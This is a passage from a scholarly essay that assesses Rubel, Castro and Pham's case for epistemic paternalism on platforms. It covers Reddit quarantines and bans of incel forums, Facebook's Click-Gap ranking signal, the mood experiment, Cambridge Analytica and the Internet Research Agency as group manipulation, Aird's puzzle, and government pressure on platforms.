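Experiments on social media users give more reason to doubt that such measures work. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter. They paid some of them to spend a month following a bot that shared 24 messages a day from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations more conservative, depending on how closely they paid attention to it. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*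 (2023), by Nyhan and colleagues, reports a larger experiment, with 23,377 people, during the 2020 US election. For three months, the researchers cut the content from like-minded sources in some users' feeds by about a third. Those users saw more from the other side, but this had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

These experiments changed what people saw without giving them anyone to talk to, so they are poor evidence about a space for deliberation. More recent evidence on contact between opponents is observational. *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (2025) links major political events with more interaction between opposing groups on Reddit, but also with declining scores for the comments they exchanged, which suggests the contact wasn't very friendly.

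Reddit has tried something close to a link to a statement. In September 2018 it quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum. A quarantine leaves a forum open but removes it from search and recommendations, and visitors have to click through a warning. The notice to r/TheRedPill also recommended resources on "positive masculinity" from a research centre at Stony Brook University. Copland (2020) recounts in *Reddit quarantined* that a senior moderator responded with a long post accusing the centre's head of tacitly endorsing abuse of men. Misogynistic terms appeared in 24.8% of posts and comments in the two months before the quarantine and 25.6% in the two months after.

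The moderators discredited the outside source they were given, as one would expect in an echo chamber. But this was not a fair test of the proposal, because the recommendation came with a punishment. A link to people whom members might trust could work better. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with former believers in the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, in which persuasion by trusted peers was one of the main reasons for giving it up. r/exredpill, a forum for people who want to leave r/TheRedPill, incel groups and similar movements, would be an obvious candidate for the link.

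### Limits on moderators' power to ban

The other proposal would change who can take part. Moderators can ban users at their own discretion, including those who might correct the group. Rubel, Castro and Pham suggest that Reddit forbid moderators to exclude anyone solely for belonging to a protected class, such as women. Reddit could enforce this by hearing appeals against bans or by suspending moderators who break the rule. For other bans, moderators would have to cite a site-wide rule or one the group had openly stated. A group could still ban its ideological opponents, but it would have to state that rule openly, which Rubel, Castro and Pham hope many groups would be unwilling to do.

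The obvious objection is that Reddit is too big for this. Some subreddits have tens of millions of users, most users are anonymous, and anyone can easily make a new account. Rubel, Castro and Pham reply that Reddit could accept appeals only from verified accounts above a certain age, penalise frivolous appeals, and investigate a moderator only after enough verified users had appealed within a given period. Software could handle much of this.

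That would make the scheme manageable, but it would also weaken it where it matters most. Women who know that a forum bans them on sight mostly won't join, and those who do may not want to verify an account to appeal to people who hate them. If a review requires twenty appeals in a month, a forum that bans thirty women a month, of whom five appeal, never reaches the threshold. The openness requirement has a similar weakness, because a forum like r/incels might be happy to announce that it bans its critics. The scheme also covers only bans, whereas Huang's findings concern the removal of individual comments. A moderator who can't ban a critic can still delete everything she writes. Huang suggests clear guidelines on removals, notices to users whose comments are removed, and monitoring of moderators for political bias, all of which would help with this.

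Moderators might object that the rules restrict their freedom. The most plausible version of this objection concerns what Rubel, Castro and Pham call quality of agency, which includes having adequate means to act on one's values. They reply that restricting freedom isn't automatically wrong, since laws against murder restrict it too. Moderators' freedom to ban also limits other people's freedom to join the conversation, and someone banned for belonging to a protected class can reasonably object.

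This is a good reply for protected classes, but it applies less well to someone banned for their opinions, who may have no right to join a group that wants to talk among itself. In that case, though, the proposal only requires moderators to write down their rule, which is a small burden.

### Two further tests

Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss neither of the following problems. They are added here as tests of the proposal to limit bans.

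A support group for women whom men have assaulted might admit only women and ban any man who joins. The moderators would exclude him strictly because of his sex, so on a literal reading the rule forbids the ban. The rule seems wrong here, because the women could not talk freely with men present, while the man loses very little and could reasonably endorse a principle that lets such groups exist. The appeals system might even make things worse, since men who wanted to harass the group could appeal in large numbers. Penalties for frivolous appeals would not stop them, because their appeals would be justified under the rule.

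The authors could allow an exception, since they speak only of "some entitlement" not to be excluded. But it would be hard to word the exception so that r/incels doesn't qualify, because incels could also say that they need a place to talk about their troubles without women. *Building Epistemically Healthier Platforms* (Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks, 2024) argues that the standards for judging an online space depend partly on its function, but that no space whose function is to deceive its users on a massive scale can count as healthy. A group that helps its members recover can do that without men, whereas a group that spends its time telling its members what women are like, and bans the women who could correct it, is systematically misleading them. This seems right, but Reddit would then have to judge what each group is for, and software that counts appeals can't do that.

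The rule may also not be paternalistic at all. Rubel, Castro and Pham call it epistemically paternalistic, which by their definition means that Reddit would adopt it just because it might improve members' beliefs. Yet when they defend it against moderators, they appeal to the freedom and the complaints of the people shut out. If Reddit adopted the rule for that reason, it would be acting out of fairness to women, not to improve incels' beliefs. Amico-Korby and colleagues point out that discounting someone's testimony just because she is a woman wrongs her, and that the wrong is at least partly epistemic. But she is the one wronged, so preventing it isn't paternalism towards the men.

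Rubel, Castro and Pham could correctly answer that whether the rule is paternalistic depends on Reddit's motive, and that it would be paternalistic if Reddit adopted it for the incels' sake. But then the best argument for the rule is not an argument for paternalism, and the rule gives little support to their conclusion that developers should engage in epistemic paternalism as a matter of course.

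### What happened to the forums

There is no direct evidence here on limiting moderators' bans, but several researchers have studied what happens when Reddit bans or quarantines a whole forum.

After Reddit banned r/incels, its leading members set up their own website, incels.co. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared the 120 days before the ban with the 120 days after. They estimated that the move reduced activity by about 777 active users and 2,651 posts a day, a 73% drop in posts from the pre-ban average. They found no significant change in toxicity.

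Their totals are less encouraging. Before the ban, 18,088 users wrote about 358,000 posts and comments. Afterwards, 2,270 users of the new site wrote about 411,000. The 73% is an estimate of the drop at the time of the ban, so activity seems to have recovered over the following months among a much smaller, more dedicated group. These people were mostly very active already, since the 286 users whom the researchers could match by name typically posted about 30% less after the move.

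Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also did not follow people who stayed on Reddit. r/braincels started in the same month as the r/incels ban, and by Copland's figures it had over 10,000 posts and comments on its busiest day in 2018. r/incels had reached only a little over 3,000 a day in early 2017. So the ban didn't remove incels from Reddit, at least until Reddit banned r/braincels as well.

That later ban may have led a few members to reconsider. Russo and colleagues estimate that it raised activity on r/exredpill by 88.4%, but only 46 more users arrived from r/braincels, which had about 50,000 users. The figure of 46 is a lower bound, since it leaves out anyone who only read the forum or changed their username. The researchers found no clear effect from quarantines.

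The most favourable evidence comes from June 2020, when Reddit banned about 2,000 forums at once. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger ones. Compared with other users, these people went on to use about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit, and the researchers found no evidence that they recreated the banned forums there. This reduction makes Reddit better for everyone else, even if the people who used fewer slurs didn't change their views.

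None of this shows what Reddit should have done about r/incels earlier. The best evidence on that comes from quarantines, though Reddit quarantined r/incels only two weeks before banning it. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, found that quarantines cut the arrival of new users by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill and by 58% at r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Existing members' levels of misogyny and racism stayed about the same. Some would-be newcomers may have gone to other sites, one of which r/TheRedPill's moderators promoted. Still, a quarantine is a kind of demotion, because it makes a forum harder to find without closing it. Rubel, Castro and Pham are probably right that demotion can't open an echo chamber, but they overlook that it can keep people from joining one.

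## Manipulation, and who should control what people see

If Click-Gap works, it changes what some people believe by quietly changing what Facebook shows them. Many people would call that manipulation, even if it leaves users better informed.

### The mood experiment and the consent principle

The natural comparison is Facebook's 2012 mood experiment, which Castro and colleagues think was wrong. They mention a critic's worry that the experiment could have killed someone, given Facebook's scale and the depressed people among its users. But they object mainly on the basis of a principle they call Consent, according to which there is a strong (though not absolute) reason to avoid using people in ways they cannot consent to. The subjects could not consent because the experiment depended on their assuming they were looking at the normal site.

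Facebook could reply that everyone knows web companies test different versions of their products on users. Castro and colleagues answer that each version in an ordinary test is a candidate for the real site, whereas in this case Facebook showed people defective versions. Facebook could also have asked for volunteers among its roughly one billion users.

Castro and colleagues contrast the experiment with the 2018 privacy update. Click-Gap resembles the update because it is a lasting change to the product with a protective purpose, but it also aims to affect people's minds, as the experiment did.

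Castro and colleagues say in Facebook's defence that it has been open about its campaign against fake news, and that people should expect whoever curates a news feed to use some discretion. This openness is limited, because a user who has read Facebook's announcement of the campaign still can't tell which posts it has demoted in her own feed.

Castro and colleagues apply their distinction between using and affecting people only to users who would have liked more fake news, not to those whose minds Facebook hopes to change, so it doesn't settle the matter. One of the main benefits they claim for Click-Gap is that it will reduce the number of people who fall ill because others refused vaccines. If Facebook wants hesitant parents to vaccinate partly so that other people's children are safe, it intends the parents' participation as a means to an end, which is how Castro and colleagues define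 using someone.

The policy can be defended against this, because the principle only counts against using people in ways they *cannot* consent to. Telling the subjects of the mood experiment about it would have spoiled it, but Click-Gap can work on users who know all about it. So Facebook's openness matters more than Castro and colleagues suggest, because it makes consent possible.

### Manipulating a group

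The consent principle concerns what a company does to individuals. Pham, Rubel and Castro (2022), in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, argue that some manipulation hardly affects any individual and is still wrong. They adapt a definition from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who thinks that manipulators are careless about the reasons of the people they influence. On their version, someone aims to manipulate a group when:

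- (a) they aim to get the group to do something by means of some tactic, and
- (b) they disregard whether the tactic reveals reasons that the group has for doing it.

They call the manipulation "emergent" when it cannot be reduced to the manipulation of individuals, does not depend on which members of the group it affects, and works through things that only groups do, such as mobilising. It can take two forms, sometimes at once. Stochastic manipulation reaches many people in the expectation that a few will change their behaviour, which is enough for it to succeed. Fragmented manipulation reaches people through local sources they trust, so that it seems to come from a genuine movement although a central group with a hidden agenda is behind it.

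Their first example comes from Trinidad and Tobago, where politics divides largely along ethnic lines. Before the 2010 election, a pensioner called Percy Villafana crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. The gesture spread on Facebook and became the symbol of a protest movement called "Do So". Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy working for the mainly Indo-Caribbean party, amplified the movement, partly by paying for graffiti that seemed to come from young people.

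Alexander Nix, who ran the company, explained the plan in a sales presentation. The campaign was meant to make all young people apathetic about voting, but young Indo-Caribbeans would still vote because their parents told them to, and young Afro-Caribbeans would not. Nix boasted that turnout among 18- to 35-year-olds differed by about 40% between the two groups and that this "swung the election by about 6%". These figures come from a sales pitch, and Nix had a reputation for exaggerating. He has denied that the company ever suppressed votes, and described the campaign as a protest against corruption.

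The figures don't fit the theory very well either. Pham and colleagues take the 6% to be the share of voters whose behaviour changed, and so suggest that the campaign needed to influence only a few people. But a 6% swing doesn't mean that 6% of voters changed their behaviour. And if the campaign really caused a 40% gap in turnout, it must have kept a large share of young Afro-Caribbeans at home.

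The other example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-supported organisation that ran fake accounts and groups in the United States around the 2016 election. The groups had names such as "Blacktivist", "Stop All Immigrants" and "LGBT United". About 126 million people saw the agency's content on Facebook, but Pham and colleagues sensibly deny that seeing it was enough to damage anyone's capacity to think.

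### How this could damage legitimacy

Pham and colleagues think the harm is to political legitimacy. In their view, a government's decisions can be legitimate because they fairly settle conflicts between what citizens want, or because they respond to well-justified beliefs about what should be done. Both kinds of legitimacy depend on trust. To show why, they imagine an assembly whose members all want to build a clinic and would all contribute to it. Vague rumours about free-riders lead each member to doubt the others, so they vote the clinic down, even though none of them is ignorant or irrational.

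This illustrates well how a group can fail even when none of its members does. It is less clear that the "Do So!" campaign had this effect. Pham and colleagues claim that individual abstainers might have been able to endorse their decision on reflection, but that young voters as a group could not. They don't explain how to tell what a group could endorse, and by Nix's account this group was divided, with part of it voting for the side that benefited. The Internet Research Agency is a better example, because it set out to turn Americans against one another and to undermine trust in the news media.

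They also doubt that such campaigns work. Aleksandr Kogan, the psychologist who supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook data, said the company had tried to sell "magic". Ted Cruz's presidential campaign credited its data-driven tactics with a win in Iowa, then dropped psychological profiling after losing South Carolina. However, Pham and colleagues cite growing evidence that psychologically targeted messages can change behaviour.

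Their definition of manipulation concerns only the manipulator's aims, so an ineffective campaign can still be manipulative, but it presumably has to have some effect to damage legitimacy. Even a campaign that changed few votes could reduce trust once people heard about it. After a 2019 documentary publicised Nix's boasts, officials from the party he had worked against questioned whether the 2010 election was legitimate.

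In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, chapter 8 of the book, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue instead that the campaigns damage legitimacy by undermining individuals' autonomy. Someone who joined "Blacktivist" and later learned that Russian agents had built it to enrage her would probably disown her support for it, so her support was inauthentic. The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different people. The chapter's fits those who joined the groups or went to their rallies, and the essay's fits the millions who scrolled past a post or two.

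### Whether Click-Gap manipulates users

Pham and colleagues don't apply their definition to Click-Gap, so any verdict on it is an inference from what they say. One awkward result for them is that Click-Gap looks stochastic, because it alters everyone's feed to change the behaviour of a few. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million parents see fewer false stories about vaccines and that one in a thousand vaccinates a child as a result. That makes 50,000 more vaccinated children, although hardly any parent has noticed a difference.

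In the 2020 essay and the book, Rubel, Castro and Pham defend Click-Gap partly on the ground that its influence on users is too slight to threaten anyone's autonomy. The argument of the 2022 essay implies that this defense is not enough, since influence can wrong a group without undermining the autonomy of any of its members.

Their defence therefore has to be that Facebook disregards users' *wishes* but not their *reasons*. Similarly, a teacher can ignore what pupils would like to study and still take care to give them good reasons for what they come to believe. Most people want accurate beliefs about vaccines. A fabricated story gives them no reason to do anything, so demoting it should make their actual reasons easier to see.

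But Click-Gap does this indirectly. It measures traffic rather than truth, and it moves posts down without choosing what replaces them. If the rest of the ranking system fills the space with whatever keeps people scrolling, users may end up no closer to the reasons they have. Click-Gap may also demote genuine reports of side effects. Facebook can answer the charge of carelessness by checking whether users end up better informed, but not just by showing that fewer people visit the demoted sites.

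Graff (2025) would say that this is the wrong question to ask about a platform. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* argues that the usual accounts of manipulation require an intention, and that it is hard to say who has the intention when an algorithm selects posts. Philosophers dispute whether companies or algorithms can have intentions, and every employee may truthfully deny having intended the result. Pham and colleagues' definition has the same problem, because it depends on what the manipulator aims at. The problem matters little for Cambridge Analytica, whose chief executive described the aim in a sales pitch, but Facebook's motives for Click-Gap are much harder to establish.

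Graff proposes treating bad online influence as a kind of negligence. On this view, influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless other considerations outweigh that wrong. Similarly, a landlord whose neglected building collapses on the tenants is in the wrong whatever he intended. For Graff, autonomy requires being able to act for good reasons and acting in line with one's broader commitments. In Graff's example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. A feed full of her friends' parties makes her feel insecure, an advertisement for concert tickets appears just then, and she buys two. One concert doesn't matter much, but if this happens most evenings, she never learns French.

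This approach is more useful for judging Click-Gap because it makes Facebook's motives irrelevant. It also shows how little Click-Gap does, since demoting fabricated stories reduces one of the risks Graff describes but does nothing about a system that learns when each user is easiest to tempt. Graff notes that moderators can remove general falsehoods, but stopping this kind of targeting would require knowing each person's weaknesses, which would be impractical and an invasion of privacy.

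### A reason to intervene that isn't paternalistic

If Pham and colleagues are right about legitimacy, platforms have a reason to act against campaigns like the Internet Research Agency's that is unrelated to improving anyone's beliefs. This too is an inference, since they propose no remedies. Facebook could demote the agency's posts to protect elections, much as a city limits exhaust fumes to protect everyone who breathes the air. This would not be paternalistic by the authors' definition, because Facebook would not be acting only because it judged that users would be epistemically better off. It also would not need to imply that users can't think for themselves.

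However, this reason supports removing or labelling accounts that disguise who runs them, rather than Click-Gap. Much of what the agency posted concerned real issues, such as police shootings, and "Do So!" began as a genuine protest. The main problem in both cases was that people could not tell who was speaking to them, not that the content was false. Click-Gap would also miss a fake group whose members only post to one another.

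A rule against disguised origins would also be safer, because it doesn't require the platform to judge which criticisms of a government people ought to hear. A platform that demoted whatever reduced trust in institutions could demote accurate reports of corruption, which reduce trust for good reason.

### Whose feed it is

A company may have no business deciding a policy alone, even if the policy manipulates nobody. Donohue thinks this is what really worries people when they complain of paternalism. In her example, it seems fine for a mother to make her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but not to insist on the colour. She may be acting for his good and regardless of his wishes in both cases, but the colour is up to him. Donohue calls the area in which a decision properly belongs to someone their "sphere of legitimate agency".

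She tentatively argues that the arrangement of the News Feed belongs jointly to the company, its users and society at large. Facebook, which about seven in ten American adults used in 2021, is so big that its choices affect what a whole society believes. It has made people depend on it for things they can't easily get elsewhere, such as contact with some friends and businesses. Users also helped build it, and the company repeatedly changed it after they signed up.

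Donohue doubts that users should therefore be able to switch Click-Gap off. Users aren't entitled to any particular arrangement of the feed, and letting them opt out could defeat the purpose of a measure against misinformation. She suggests that elected officials or regulators might have a better claim to decide than individual users do. She concludes that users have a complaint about how little control they have over their own feeds and how little collective say they have over the algorithm, but not about Click-Gap itself.

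*Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, points out that it is hard to give users a collective say through schemes that the company runs, such as Meta's Community Notes, which consult users one by one on the platform's terms. In Myanmar, Facebook at first ignored local organisations that warned about its role in the genocide, and responded only once the United Nations and the international press supported them. This suggests that users need institutions outside the platform to speak for them.

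Donohue also objects that Rubel, Castro and Pham treat autonomy as a quantity to increase. On their view, she says, someone could support her autonomy by ensuring that she heard only true information, because she would then endorse her beliefs on reflection. Yet keeping other views from her might wrongly intrude on decisions that are hers to make, even if those views were false.

The charge is fair as a criticism of Rubel, Castro and Pham's case for Click-Gap, which counts protection from inauthentic beliefs as a gain in autonomy, but it is less fair to their theory as a whole. Someone who hears only what a company has approved, even if all of it is true, has a severely constrained information environment and is exposed to the company's arbitrary decisions. On their theory, both of these damage autonomy. They could accept Donohue's example, but they would then have to say how much a platform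 may hide before users' autonomy begins to suffer.

### Aird's puzzle

Aird (2022), in *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that epistemic paternalism can be justified and effective, and asks who could be trusted to carry it out. Aird's argument concerns misinformation about Covid-19, and runs roughly as follows:

1. There is some reason to adopt epistemically paternalistic policies against it.
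2. Whoever runs such policies should be well placed to serve people's epistemic interests reliably.
3. Only governments and very large companies have the power to run them.
4. Governments and very large companies are not well placed to serve those interests reliably.
5. So nobody can adopt the policies.

To support the fourth premise, Aird cites a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its algorithm was pushing users towards radical content and did not fix it, and argues that companies will put their duties to shareholders first. Aird's examples of government manipulation include the manipulated evidence for the Iraq War and China's concealment of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Aird's other British example is weaker, because the bus with the false claim that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week belonged to Vote Leave, a campaign group, while the government officially supported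 remaining.

Aird adds that the puzzle may be unavoidable. Conspiracy theories probably flourish where institutions are untrustworthy, so nobody should be trusted with epistemic paternalism in the places that need it most.

The conclusion is too strong. At most, the premises show that unfit institutions *shouldn't* adopt such policies, and even that doesn't follow if the alternatives are worse. Aird has in mind removing posts and banning speakers, which may require new powers, at least for governments. But a platform already decides what everybody sees. If Facebook gives up demotion, the same untrustworthy company will still rank posts by other criteria, such as how well they hold people's attention. Aird's evidence that Facebook tolerates harmful content for profit is, if anything, a reason to *require* it to do something about misinformation.

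The puzzle is a bigger problem for the authors' conclusion that epistemic paternalism should be routine online. One ranking signal adds little to Facebook's power, but a general duty to improve what people believe could justify much more. Aird is right that a government or company could later use the tools for other purposes, such as burying stories about its own misconduct.

### Pressure from governments

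Castro and colleagues cite a German proposal to fine Facebook over fake news as an example of the official pressure behind Click-Gap. Fear of fines is another motive that fits badly with the words "just because" in their definition. More importantly, such pressure means that officials may be partly deciding what people see, without passing a law that anyone could challenge.

This complaint reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users sued federal agencies and officials for allegedly pressing platforms to restrict protected speech, including posts about Covid-19. They sued the government because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

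In June 2024 the Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had not shown that they were likely to suffer further restrictions as a result of the officials' pressure. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had often used their own judgment. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, or at what point persuading a platform becomes coercing it. The ruling also doesn't prevent Facebook from demoting posts on its own initiative.

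The danger of such pressure depends a great deal on the country. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* describes Facebook in India censoring posts about Kashmiri freedom that the constitution protects but the ruling party dislikes. A system that mostly demotes fabricated stories in one country could demote the opposition's posts in another, without Facebook changing its stated policy.

### The authors' best reply

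Rubel and colleagues have a good answer to Donohue and Aird in the non-domination condition of their theory of freedom. A company that can rearrange the news for billions of people as it pleases has arbitrary power over them, even if it treats them well. It has that power with or without Click-Gap, so abandoning Click-Gap would not make anyone freer. Making the power less arbitrary would help, for example by letting publishers appeal, giving independent auditors access to the error rates, and requiring officials to make their requests to platforms in public.

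If Rubel, Castro and Pham reply this way, their argument that Click-Gap leaves users' freedom intact shows only that Facebook isn't interfering with what users do, which by their own theory is not enough for freedom. They can fairly say that Click-Gap adds little to a power that Facebook already had. But if they want platforms to practise epistemic paternalism routinely, they should make it conditional on limits to that power, and their defence of Click-Gap doesn't include any.
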